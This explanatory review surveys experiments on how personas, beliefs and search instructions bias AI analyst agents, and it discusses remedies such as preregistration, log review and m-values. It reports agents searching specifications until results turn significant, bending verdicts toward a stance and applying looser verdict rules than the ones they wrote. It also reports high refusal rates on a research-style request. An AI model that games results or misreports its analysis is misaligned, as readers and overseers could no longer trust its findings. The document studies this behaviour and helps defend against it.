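Researchers have had a similar dispute about people. According to one influential theory, skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their political identity, which makes them more polarised than others. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested this theory in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* by asking a representative sample of Americans to interpret tables of numbers about five contentious issues.

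Such a table might show that crime fell in 140 of 200 cities that restricted guns and in 40 of 50 cities that did not. A hasty reader compares 140 with 40 and concludes that the restrictions worked. The correct comparison is between the rates, 70% with restrictions and 80% without, which supports the opposite conclusion. A reader who dislikes the first conclusion has a reason to check the arithmetic, while one who likes it may stop there.

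Stagnaro and colleagues found that participants read the tables more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics, even after controlling for prior beliefs. Participants who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them, and their political bias was no larger. Allen and Peterson, by contrast, report that more capable language models are more susceptible.

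A prompt can give a model a political identity by assigning it a persona. Dash and colleagues (2025) found that assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) cite this work but leave personas out, to test whether the cues that sway people are enough to sway a model.

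Pate and colleagues repeated four studies of American political opinion on ten models. In one, some participants learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them follow their party's position more closely. The researchers compared the models' average support for each policy, or the change in it, with the human pattern across all conditions. No model matched the human pattern closely. The models' rank correlations, each averaged over the studies, ranged from −0.08 to 0.42.

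A weak correlation with the human pattern does not show that the cues had no effect, because a model may respond to them differently than people do. Many comparisons are missing because the models often gave no usable answer. A model without a persona has no party to be loyal to, so a reminder of party loyalty probably has little effect. The four studies also concern opinions and the strength of arguments, so they can't show how a model with a political persona would read a table of results.

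### One set of results, four instructions

Balani and Panda came closer to an analyst's work by giving the model fixed summaries of results. Because the model had no analysis to run, their experiment can show whether an instruction changes how it interprets the same numbers. This was unclear when Claude Code's verdicts on the immigration question moved much further than its estimates.

The experiment used four invented sets of results. One contained a real effect, and another a difference explained by response length. The third showed no effect in a sample large enough to detect one. The fourth also showed no significant effect, but had only 24 observations, too few to tell whether one existed. For each set, the model wrote 30 reports under each of four instructions: a neutral request, a request for honesty, an order to look only for flaws, and an order to build the strongest positive case.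 An AI judge compared every report with the correct interpretation. The table gives the share of reports whose conclusion the judge marked as wrong.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Look for flaws | Build a positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Difference explained by length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

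The instruction to look for flaws made the model cast doubt on a real effect. The model cited the sample size, for instance, or argued that the effects were suspiciously uniform, but it did not invent a null result. It had been told not to look for positive interpretations, so it was partly following instructions, but someone who read only the report would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In the last row, the instruction moved the conclusion away from what the user wanted, so the 100% does not reflect motivated reasoning. Most of the reports that were supposed to make a positive case from the small study did not claim an effect. The judge marked them wrong because they called the result a credible null, when 24 observations could not rule out a real effect.

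In Balani and Panda's table, two combinations account for 59 of the 88 wrong conclusions (67%), though they write that the two account for nearly all of them. The instruction to look for flaws produced another 21 on the small study.

The judge's contradictory labels add further uncertainty. Of the 30 reports that looked for flaws in the real effect, it marked 29 as wrong and all 30 as shifted in tone only, a label for reports that reach the right conclusion in slanted language. A report can't be both, so some of the 29 (97%) marked wrong may have accepted the effect but described it harshly.

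A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) contains 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as higher enrolment.

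The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Llama 3.1 8B changed the most, by the equivalent of leaving out one extra unfavourable fact in every 11 summaries. But all 12 configurations put favourable facts earlier and described the evidence in more favourable language. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

The result on omission may not carry over to a full analysis. Six facts fit easily into a short summary, and a reader who knows the list would notice if one were missing. An analyst agent that has produced dozens of estimates has to omit or condense most of them in its conclusion.

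### Two investors and one company report

A model often reads only part of a long document, so a stance can affect which passages it sees as well as how it interprets them. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *The Analyst in the Prompt*. They tested twelve models with downloadable weights on annual and quarterly reports from large American companies, 3,575 in total.

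Their software divides a report into short passages and retrieves the eight that best match a query. The model then gives the company an evidence score from −1 (a poor outlook) to +1 (a good one). Its instructions state that this score must not depend on any role or user, although a second score, for personal advice, may.

Asaad and colleagues compared three setups. In the first, the model plays a particular kind of investor, and the search query includes that role, so the model may read different passages for different roles. In the second, the model still plays the investor but reads the same eight passages for every role. In the third, the passages are again the same, but the model is a neutral analyst and the prompt describes the investor as the user.

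The worked example is a quarterly report that Coca-Cola filed in October 2023. It mentions $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion. One role was a long-only investor, who profits when shares rise, and the other was a short seller, who profits when they fall. When each role retrieved its own passages, their evidence scores differed by 1.20. The passage about cash ranked second for the long-only investor but was not in the short seller's top eight.

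Given identical passages, the model scored the evidence +0.20 and recommended buying when prompted to act as a long-only investor, but scored it −0.30 and recommended selling when prompted to act as a short seller. When the prompt attributed similar outlooks to the user instead, the scores were between +0.10 and +0.20, and the model recommended holding the shares each time.

The choice of passages contributed more to the Coca-Cola gap than interpretation did, although Asaad and colleagues attribute the larger part to interpretation. When the passages were identical, the gap was 0.50, or 42% of the original 1.20. They picked this report because, of all 3,575, it had the largest gap between the two roles. Such a large gap probably arose because the role and the passages pushed in the same direction, so it was likely to shrink once the passages were the same. The example shows that a role can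 reverse the reading of identical text, but not how often that happens.

The averages over all the reports are better evidence. For the four outlooks with the strongest effects, 69% of a role's effect on the evidence score remained when every role read the same passages, with a range from 44% to 89% across the models. Interpretation therefore accounted for most of the effect. This share may depend on the retrieval system, because two roles typically had about six of their eight passages in common even when they used their own queries, which limited how much the choice of passages could affect the score.

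These scores have no known right answer. Asaad and colleagues measured how far a role moved the score from a neutral analyst's, but the neutral analyst could be wrong, and a short seller's pessimistic reading of Coca-Cola may even be better. The model still failed, because its role affected a score that its instructions required to be independent of the role.

### A model's role and a user's profile

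A role is the identity assigned to the model, and a profile describes whom it is advising. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the table shows how far each outlook moved the evidence score from neutral in either direction. Each pair of names is a role and its closest matching profile. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance criteria.

| Outlook (role / profile) | Role, own passages | Role, same passages | Profile, same passages |
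|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller / protection from losses | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Risk manager / risk-averse | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Long-only investor / long-only growth | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| ESG investor / ESG-focused | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Other models showed the same tendency. Presenting the short seller's outlook as a profile instead of a role removed between 51% and 87% of the effect that remained when the passages were identical.

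Part of this reduction may come from wording. The short seller's role includes an instruction to "probe for accounting concerns", and the long-only investor's role includes one to lean towards finding strengths, which is close to a search instruction, while the profiles only describe what the user prefers. The profile set-up also casts the model as a careful analyst who must reason only from the evidence, an instruction the investor roles lack.

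In two models tested by Asaad and colleagues, a profile had only 16% to 39% of a role's effect, whether or not the model also gave a second score for personal advice. The second score was therefore not the main reason profiles had less effect. To isolate the difference between a role and a profile, an experimenter would have to use the same description for both, changing only "you are" to "the user is".

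A stance can bias a model's estimates even when it is attributed to the user, as in the hospital experiment, where the newest models moved their estimates towards the user's goal. But that user asked for a particular result, whereas the investor profiles describe a general outlook and the instructions give the model a separate place to use that outlook.

The advantage of a profile was also much smaller outside finance. Asaad and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on government reports, reviews of medical trials and court opinions. By design, the evidence supported the conclusion the model had to assess, so any move away from "supports" was an error. Roles moved its scores by only 0.024 on the government reports and 0.012 on the court opinions. On the medical reviews, roles such as clinician or patient advocate moved the score by 0.114, not far below the median of 0.14 in finance. Attributing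 the same outlook to the user instead reduced this shift by only 11%, compared with 80% in finance.

Asaad and colleagues suggest that a profile helps less where the task leaves less room for interpretation. This explanation fits the government reports and court opinions, but not the medical reviews, where the roles had considerable influence. The medical reviews are the closest of the four document types to the scientific questions that analyst agents work on, and there a user's profile affected the evidence score almost as much as a role did.

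## What the experiments share and why they disagree

The experiments on prompted stances differ in their models, their prompts and the freedom they gave the agent. The first table compares the set-ups.

| Experiment | Models | Stance | Specifications per run | One result required? | Estimand fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Belief prompts and search instructions | Up to the agent | Yes | Yes |
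| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rerun on GPT-5.4 | Opposite beliefs, recalled in every round | 100 | Yes | Only in one rerun |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | One-sentence belief, or a search instruction | 53 and 18 on average (neutral prompt) | No, only a verdict | No |
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex | Increasing pressure for significance | Up to the agent | Yes | By each paper's question |
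| Allen and Peterson | Fourteen models | User wants to show an effect, or none | Up to the agent | Yes | No |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, simulated data | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol | Request for a compelling finding | Medians of 90 to 378 tests, by the agents' own counts | Yes | No |

The second table gives the results.

| Experiment | Measured | Did estimates move? | Did verdicts move? |
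|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Estimate, p-value, verdict | p-values fell under search instructions | Yes, by 34 to 66 points between the extreme prompts |
| Miao and colleagues | Headline effect | Yes, a persona gap of 0.020 | No verdict recorded |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, belief | All estimates, verdict | Hardly | From 2 to 5 and from 3 to 4 of 20 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, search | All estimates, verdict | Slightly | From 2 to 18 and from 3 to 5 of 20 |
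| Asher and colleagues | Main estimate | Only after some rewording of the request | No verdict recorded |
| Allen and Peterson | Estimated price effect | Yes, in the newest models | No separate verdict |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, simulated data | p-value of the chosen finding | Significant in 54% to 98% of runs with no true effect | No separate verdict |

The runs on simulated data had no neutral condition, so they show how often agents find something when asked to, but not how much the request changed the results. Balani and Panda, as well as Asaad and colleagues, gave their models fixed evidence, so their experiments have no estimates to compare.

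### What recurs

Two of the experiments tested belief prompts and search instructions on the same models and data, and in both the search instructions changed verdicts more. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest gap between their two belief prompts. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code gave 5 supportive verdicts under one prompt and 18 under the other. A difference that large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments if the two prompts had the same effect. Codex is the exception, with supportive verdicts in 4 and 5 runs.

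Models also reach different verdicts under the same prompt. With the search instruction, Claude Code's verdicts differed from Codex's by as much as they differed between Claude Code's two prompts.

A stance can change an agent's methods without changing its average estimate, partly because some choices have little effect on the estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated that 15 major choices could explain 22% of the variation among a run's estimates for Codex, but only about 1% for Claude Code and 2% for human teams. Claude Code could therefore change its choice of countries or its regression method without changing its estimates much.

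The same choices explained 60% of the deviance in Claude Code's verdicts, 26% in Codex's and 12% in the human teams'. This pattern is consistent with an agent whose conclusion depends more on its methods than on its numbers, but a statistical model with 15 predictors can fit chance patterns when there are only 20 runs, each with one verdict.

### Two answers from the same immigration data

The experiments disagree most clearly about how much belief prompts change estimates on the immigration question. Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposite beliefs reported clearly different effects, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that an anti-immigration belief barely changed the average estimate.

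These measurements differ, but the results still conflict when put on a similar scale. If a negative and significant headline effect counts as support for the hypothesis, 12 of the 17 anti-immigration agents whose results passed review in the persona experiment (71%) found support, whereas Claude Code declared support in 25% of its runs with a similar belief.

The belief may not explain all of that difference. Most of the models in the persona experiment gave negative estimates, so neutral agents that had to choose one headline estimate might also have chosen a significant negative one quite often.

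### Wording and repetition

Miao and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply throughout a session, and reminded the model of it in every round of the task. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, in a sentence at the start of the task.

The prompts also described earlier research differently. Each persona believed that existing evidence generally favoured its view. Alizadeh and colleagues' task reported an earlier null result, and their agents could search the web for more research on the question. If the belief prompt kept the rest of the neutral task, as it appears to have done, the agent held a belief but also read that a published study contradicted it, which gave it a good reason to stay close to the null result.

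Repeating the reminders may have mattered, since the gap between personas appeared only after round one. But the agents also saw more results in each round, and no experiment has varied the reminders and the results separately.

### Opposite personas and a forced choice

Comparing two opposite personas captures the shifts on both sides, while comparing one persona with a neutral control captures only one. Choosing a single result also makes a gap easier to see than averaging over every model in a run.

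Suppose that exploration and selection each contributed half of the final persona gap of 0.020. The gap would then have grown from about zero in round one to 0.010 in round ten. If it grew evenly, the average gap over all hundred models would be 0.005. If both personas had also moved equally far from neutral, the difference between one persona and a neutral control would be

0.005 / 2 = 0.0025,

an eighth of the headline gap. An experiment that averages all estimates and tests one belief could therefore find almost nothing in agents that behaved in exactly the same way.

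In the persona study, the pro-immigration agents probably ended up further than the anti-immigration agents from what a neutral agent would have reported, since 71% of all the statistical models that passed review had negative estimates. Gunsilius and colleagues read the average z-statistics from a figure in that study as −2.3 for anti-immigration agents and +1.9 for pro-immigration agents. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only the anti-immigration belief, which may have less effect on these data than the pro-immigration one.

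Their agents also had less freedom in their analyses. Every plan covered at least 14 combinations of a welfare outcome and an immigration measure, so an agent could not easily leave out an unfavourable outcome. The task focused on advanced welfare states, and half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries from an earlier study. Claude Code also usually entered stock and flow together in its main regression, so it did not have to choose between them. In the persona experiment, that choice was most closely tied to the sign of the estimate.

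But a gap between personas remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the immigration measure. A gap can therefore occur without freedom over those two choices, although that freedom may have made the gap larger.

### Too few runs

The verdicts in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues are also too few to show a moderate effect. Claude Code's support verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 5 of 20 under the belief prompt. Fisher's exact test treats the total of seven support verdicts as fixed and gives the probability that chance would divide them between the two prompts at least this unevenly. If the prompt has no effect, the probability that exactly *k* of the seven fall among the neutral runs is

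C(20, *k*) × C(20, 7 − *k*) / C(40, 7),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. The probabilities for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 add up to 0.204. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.41. The table shows how many support verdicts the belief prompt would have needed.

| Support verdicts under the belief prompt | Two-sided p-value against 2 of 20 |
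|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 0.41 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.24 |
| 7 of 20 | 0.13 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.065 |
| 9 of 20 | 0.031 |

The support rate would have had to rise from 10% to 45% to count as significant. If the belief prompt really raises the rate from 10% to 25%, as the counts suggest, an experiment with 20 runs per prompt would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time. Even a true rise from 10% to 50% would be significant in only about three-quarters of experiments that size. Detecting the rise from 10% to 25% in 80% of experiments would take roughly 110 runs per prompt.

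The finding that a belief did not change the verdicts is therefore weak evidence that beliefs have no effect. But the number of runs can't fully explain why the experiments disagree, because the persona experiment also had 20 agents per group. It still showed a clear gap because its two groups chose very different headline results.

### What the reruns rule out

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with the original prompts and three models. In the table, a negative difference in z means the results followed the assigned beliefs.

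| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive effect | Difference in average z (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original experiment | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rerun | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 (−5.3 to −3.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | +0.4 (0.1 to 0.8) |
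| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 (0.0 to 0.5) |

The −4.2 comes from the original paper's supplementary figure. The main text gives −5.7, and Gunsilius and colleagues note the discrepancy but don't explain it.

The rerun on Sonnet 4.6 makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the original gap. It also rules out data errors as the cause. In the file that Miao and colleagues distributed, a faulty merge assigned some respondents to the wrong country and put some survey answers in the wrong columns. Gunsilius and colleagues rebuilt the file from the original surveys. The difference in z was −4.5 on the corrected file and −3.8 on the faulty one. Gunsilius and colleagues suspect that the merge errors affected only the distributed file, not the published analysis.

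By rerunning their experiment with GPT-5.4 and with shuffled data, Miao and colleagues had already shown that the gap did not require an Anthropic model or a real effect of immigration.

The results for the two newer models show that the prompts, the reminders, the hundred models and the forced choice are not enough by themselves to produce a gap, so the choice of language model matters too. Alizadeh and colleagues used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the models that showed a gap, so a difference between language models is a plausible reason for the conflict. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 might also have resisted the personas, but nobody has tested them with the persona design, or Sonnet 4.6 with the single-sentence belief.

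None of the reruns removed the reminders, shortened the search or compared a persona's headline results with those of neutral agents. Wording, repetition, the forced choice and the one-sided comparison are therefore all still possible explanations, and several may have combined to produce the effect.

### Models released since mid-2026

Most of the evidence comes from models that were no longer current by December 2026. The experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues are the main test of later models, though developers have since released newer ones.

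None of Sonnet 5.5's 40 agents reported a significant effect that matched its persona, compared with 59% of Sonnet 4.6's agents. That result puts Sonnet 5.5's true rate below about 9%, so the small number of runs does not explain why the persona gap disappeared.

More careful statistics may explain part of the change. The agent that repaired each headline analysis ran the same model as the analyst, so newer analysts were paired with newer repair agents, which may have been more careful about standard errors. Larger standard errors would make significant results rarer even if the estimates still differed. But they would not normally reverse the direction of a difference, and the small differences that remained went in the opposite direction to the assigned beliefs. So the newer models probably did stop following their personas, at least in this design.

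Gunsilius and colleagues got a similar result in a more realistic test. They gave GPT-6-Luna a request written as if from a researcher whose team works with groups that favour more open immigration. The researcher was preparing a brief for a policy roundtable and wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on all six welfare questions, and every estimate was negative. It then reported the clearest one, even though it was unfavourable to the client's position. In countries where immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.012).

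The researchers ran the request 20 times, and 13 runs led with this analysis. When a matching request came from a team that wanted less immigration, 11 of 20 runs led with it. The user's politics made no clear difference, although a comparison this small could miss a shift of 20 or 30 percentage points. The request also described the user's politics but assigned the agent no political identity, and Asaad and colleagues found that a user's profile usually has less effect than an assigned role.

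In another test, GPT-6-Luna still selected results when asked to. It received 108 regressions on the immigration data and a rule for choosing which one to report. One rule was to report the regression with the most negative or most positive test statistic. Another was to report a regression named in advance if it was significant in the preferred direction, and otherwise the most favourable alternative. The agent followed these rules in all of roughly 1,600 runs. Because the rules left nothing to judgment, the test shows that the agent obeys explicit search instructions, but not how it would interpret vaguer ones.

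Of the 108 regressions on the same menu, even the most positive had a p-value of 0.755. All of them used the immigrant share (a stock measure), so a pro-immigration analyst who kept to that measure and to country-level averages had no significant positive result to report. The many positive headlines in the persona experiment must have depended on other choices, such as flow measures or individual-level data.

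Newer models also differ in which requests they refuse. When asked to lead with the most statistically compelling finding in the data from Card and Krueger's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined in 97% of runs, GPT-6-Luna in 3 of 3,000 and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. Sonnet sometimes recognised the study, but it declined just as often when the researchers disguised the data.

When asked for a compelling finding in the simulated data, however, the same model, Sonnet 5.5, reported a significant result in 74 of 100 datasets with no true effect. Opus 5.5 did so in 52 of 97, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 of 100 and GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99. A model can therefore ignore an assigned belief and refuse an explicit request for the strongest statistics, but still search for a significant result when the request sounds like ordinary research.

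## Detecting and limiting the effect of a stance

A stance can influence how an agent plans an analysis, revises it after seeing results, picks a headline result and turns that result into a verdict. A user can add another bias by running the agent several times and keeping the most convenient run. Each remedy prevents only some of these biases.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Fixing the estimand stops the agent from answering a more convenient question, but offers only weak protection on its own. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in every run, and support rates still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between their extreme prompts. Miao and colleagues found a gap between personas even after prescribing both the outcome and the measure of immigration.

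Fixing the whole specification goes further, because the agent can't drop a choice that leads to an unwelcome result. *Code availability is not enough* (Zhang and Peng, 2026) proposes a format for recording a specification. For each decision, the analyst records the problem, the choice, the reason, and the input and output variables. The paper's main example is a study of the age at which Americans start smoking. In one entry, the problem is which ages to include, the choice is people under 80, and the reason is that the survey records anyone older as 80.

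A language model that had not seen the published paper turned the example's 14 entries into code. The code reproduced the paper's coefficients, so the entries contained everything needed for that result. A reader who disagrees with some of the choices can list alternatives in a second file. Listing one alternative for one decision and two for another gives 2 × 3 = 6 analyses, including the original.

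A written analysis plan limits the effect of a stance only if the analyst completes it before seeing any results, since an agent can write a sensible reason for almost any choice afterwards. Someone also has to compare the finished work with the plan. On the immigration question, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that Claude Code's plans implied 20.3 specifications on average. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's neutral runs produced an average of 53 estimates. If the two counts are comparable, most of the estimates were not in the plan, which leaves plenty of room to search for a preferred result.

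A stricter approach keeps agents from seeing results while they make their choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) does this in a reanalysis of 324 papers. While agents prepare and check the data, they may not estimate the relationship between the treatment (the event or policy each paper studies) and any outcome. One agent then fixes the method of inference and the list of alternative specifications before any agent estimates them.

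This would prevent the drift that separated Miao and colleagues' personas after the first round, but it would not prevent bias in the first plan. The agents in the finance study also begin by reproducing each paper's main estimate, so at least some of them know the published result.

A written verdict rule limits the last step, in which the agent interprets its estimates. Runs without a rule explained little of the change in Claude Code's verdicts on the immigration question, but in some runs the agent wrote a rule and then judged the results by a looser one. So it is safer to have a short program apply the rule.

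In fewer than 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs, the agent confused the direction of the hypothesis, for example by declaring support when the estimate was in the opposite direction. The AI auditor did not catch these errors consistently, so the researchers used a program to compare the sign of each estimate with the prediction and correct the verdict.

### Disclosing the prompt

Bertran and colleagues also argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts, as they publish code and data. Readers can then see a stance that was left out of the report. In the stronger of their search instructions, for instance, they told the agent not to mention the instruction in its report.

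Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warn of "PARKing" (prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes), in which a researcher rewrites a prompt until the output fits the hypothesis. They want researchers to register their prompts in advance and document every later change. Honest documentation would reveal a search through different wordings but not repeated runs of the same prompt, so researchers should also report how many runs they made and what they did with the results.

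Disclosure also lets a reader measure a stance's effect, rather than guess it from the wording, by running the analysis repeatedly with and without the stance. Detecting a rise in the support rate from 10% to 25% takes about 110 runs per prompt. Each run cost $1.68 in Miao and colleagues' experiment, so the 220 runs for both prompts would cost about $370.

Kosch and Feger also advise against using language models for most data analysis, because the models are biased and their output varies. For an analyst agent, this objection applies mainly to the choice of analysis. Once the agent has written its code, anyone can run it on the same data and get the same estimate, unless the method uses random numbers.

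### Preregistration when the data already exist

Researchers normally preregister a plan before they collect the data. The immigration surveys already exist, so a user could run an agent on them many times, find a favourable specification and then register it as the plan. Each run by Miao and colleagues took only about 15 minutes.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions of an experiment. It is responding to an earlier argument that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper accepts that dishonest researchers can lie in a registration, but argues that a public record makes the lie riskier and easier to detect. When the data already exist, however, the record can't show which analyses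 the user ran before registering.

A similar problem arises when researchers use a language model to label texts, because anyone can try many prompts on an existing model. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily this produces false results. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then tested whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. In 94.4% of the cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

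These models are from GPT-4o's generation, so current models may do better. Unlike the errors in analyst agents, labelling errors enter the data before the statistical analysis begins, so even a fully specified regression will carry them into the estimate. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every model and prompt in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard. The researcher tests a procedure on current models and registers it, including the prompts, settings, statistical tests and criteria for which future models will qualify. When the first qualifying model is released, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it. The researcher cannot tune the prompts against this model because it does not exist at the time of registration. Among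 the models in the study, the median wait for a new release was about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the settings and whether the model labelled items singly or in batches. In one task, the model judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. In the other, it read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged on which of two consecutive days the person had eaten fewer calories. The table shows their results and how often any usable combination of model and configuration gave a false result.

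| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Combinations with a false result | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False results that did not recur on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

On the food diaries, a configuration that had given a false result on one model also gave one on the next model 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate of 24%. Choosing a configuration because it worked on the old model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the new one. On the peer reviews, the recurrence rate was 26%, about twice the overall rate of 12%, so some of the advantage remained. In both tasks, the protocol mainly removed the benefit of searching and did not make the labels more accurate.

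The threshold for the food diaries is also very low, since a model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Only 2 of the 44 false results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance in a one-sided test. Many of the others could be small fluctuations unlikely to recur on any model, so the test shows less about prompts that produce a strong false effect.

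Thomas and colleagues also registered their own test in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had given a false result on the last model before registration, only one did so on the first qualifying model afterwards. The share blocked was therefore six of seven (86%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%.

### Whether the protocol works for analyst agents

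Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into autonomous AI scientists, but they tested it only on labelling, and its protection doesn't fully carry over to an agent that builds the analysis. A new labelling model produces new labels, which restores the main condition of preregistration, that the data do not exist yet. But a new analyst agent works on the same dataset as the old one, so if the user has already found a favourable specification and registers its code, the next model will run the code and get the same result.

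If a user registers only the task prompt, the next model chooses the specification. This would stop the user from tuning the prompt to one model's quirks, and it might have blocked the effect of the immigration personas, which affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5.5. However, a request that many models follow, such as Gunsilius and colleagues' request to four agents for a compelling finding, would still affect the next model.

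One way to limit the effect of a stance is to register an analyst agent's code and verdict rule, then apply them to new data, such as the next wave of a survey. If no new data are coming, an independent party could withhold part of the dataset until the user has registered a plan. Both approaches test a fixed analysis on observations that did not influence it, whichever model wrote the code. However, they take longer or reduce the sample size, and they would not remove a bias shared by the old and new data, such as an omitted confounder.

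### Reviewing the report and the log

A reviewer who reads only the report has little chance of detecting a search across specifications. Reviewers who saw a summary of one specification passed most of the persona-driven analyses. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, AI auditors that read only the finished paper detected four kinds of methodological pitfall at a rate close to chance. Auditors that also had the logs and code did significantly better on all four. The study recommends that journals require both logs and code.

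A full log shows the prompt, the order of the analyses and the results the agent left out. A reviewer can use it to check whether the agent wrote its verdict rule before or after seeing the estimates, and to compare the main reported result with the agent's first results.

Bertran and colleagues used an auditor that read the logs of the runs. It flagged overstated conclusions and searches through specifications far more often under the search instructions than under the other prompts. But it excluded about as many runs under the belief prompts as under the neutral one. A belief can influence an analysis through many small choices that are each easy to defend, so a reader may find nothing wrong in a single log.

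A log also covers only one run. A user who runs an agent 20 times can submit the best run with a complete and accurate log, and the reviewer will not know about the other 19. An institution could prevent this by running the agent on its own servers and keeping a numbered record of every attempt, but only if the user has no access to the data elsewhere.

### Rerunning a published specification

A reviewer can also give the published specification to new agents and see how much their results vary. Bertran and colleagues did this with the written specification of Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the soccer study. The agents could depart from it where they thought this was justified. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion.

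The team's written specification evidently left little room for different answers. If the estimates had varied widely, the agents' choices would have shown which details the specification lacked, such as the control variables, the rule for outliers or the method for standard errors. But this was only one specification on a famous dataset, and the agents may have known the published results. A harder test would use an unfamiliar dataset and give the same specification to agents with opposite stances. Any remaining gap between their estimates would show how much a stance can change the result through choices the specification leaves open.

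Zhang and Peng tried a similar exercise on 25 of the 29 teams that analyzed the soccer data, reconstructing each team's analysis once. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the analytic decisions from a simplified version of each team's report and wrote new code from them. The resulting odds ratios were close to the published ones for 19 teams and further off for the other six.

Two of the six gaps came from errors in the new code, which ran without a warning but arranged the data incorrectly. Three came from flaws in the reports. One report named the referee's country as a variable when the team had used the player's country, another described its controls ambiguously, and a third did not state how the software had coded a categorical variable. Zhang and Peng could not explain the sixth. A failed rerun therefore needs investigation before anyone blames the original analysts.

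An agent can pick a specification for its result and then document it perfectly, so a successful rerun doesn't show that the original choice was fair. To detect this, a reviewer needs to know what results the other specifications would have given.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues designed the m-value, short for multiverse value, for this purpose. It measures how unusual a result is among other defensible analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value depends on what the same analysis would give on other samples.

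Let *t*₀ be the reported result, such as a Z statistic. Let *A* be an analysis drawn at random from a reference set, and *T*(*A*) the result it gives on the actual data. Then

m = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀]}.

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares of the reference set, the share with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it. A two-sided p-value uses the same doubling. If a report were a random draw from the reference set, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

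Agentic Bootstrap is the method for building the reference set. On the immigration question, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote three personas, one against immigration, one in favour of it and one with no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents per persona each fitted 100 specifications and saved them all, which gave about 6,000.
3. Miao and colleagues removed specifications without a usable estimate and standard error, and an AI reviewer rejected those with major errors. That left 4,392.
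4. They compared each human result with the distribution of the agents' Z statistics.

Each run cost about $1.68, so the 60 runs cost about $100. One reference set can be used for every published claim about the same question and data.

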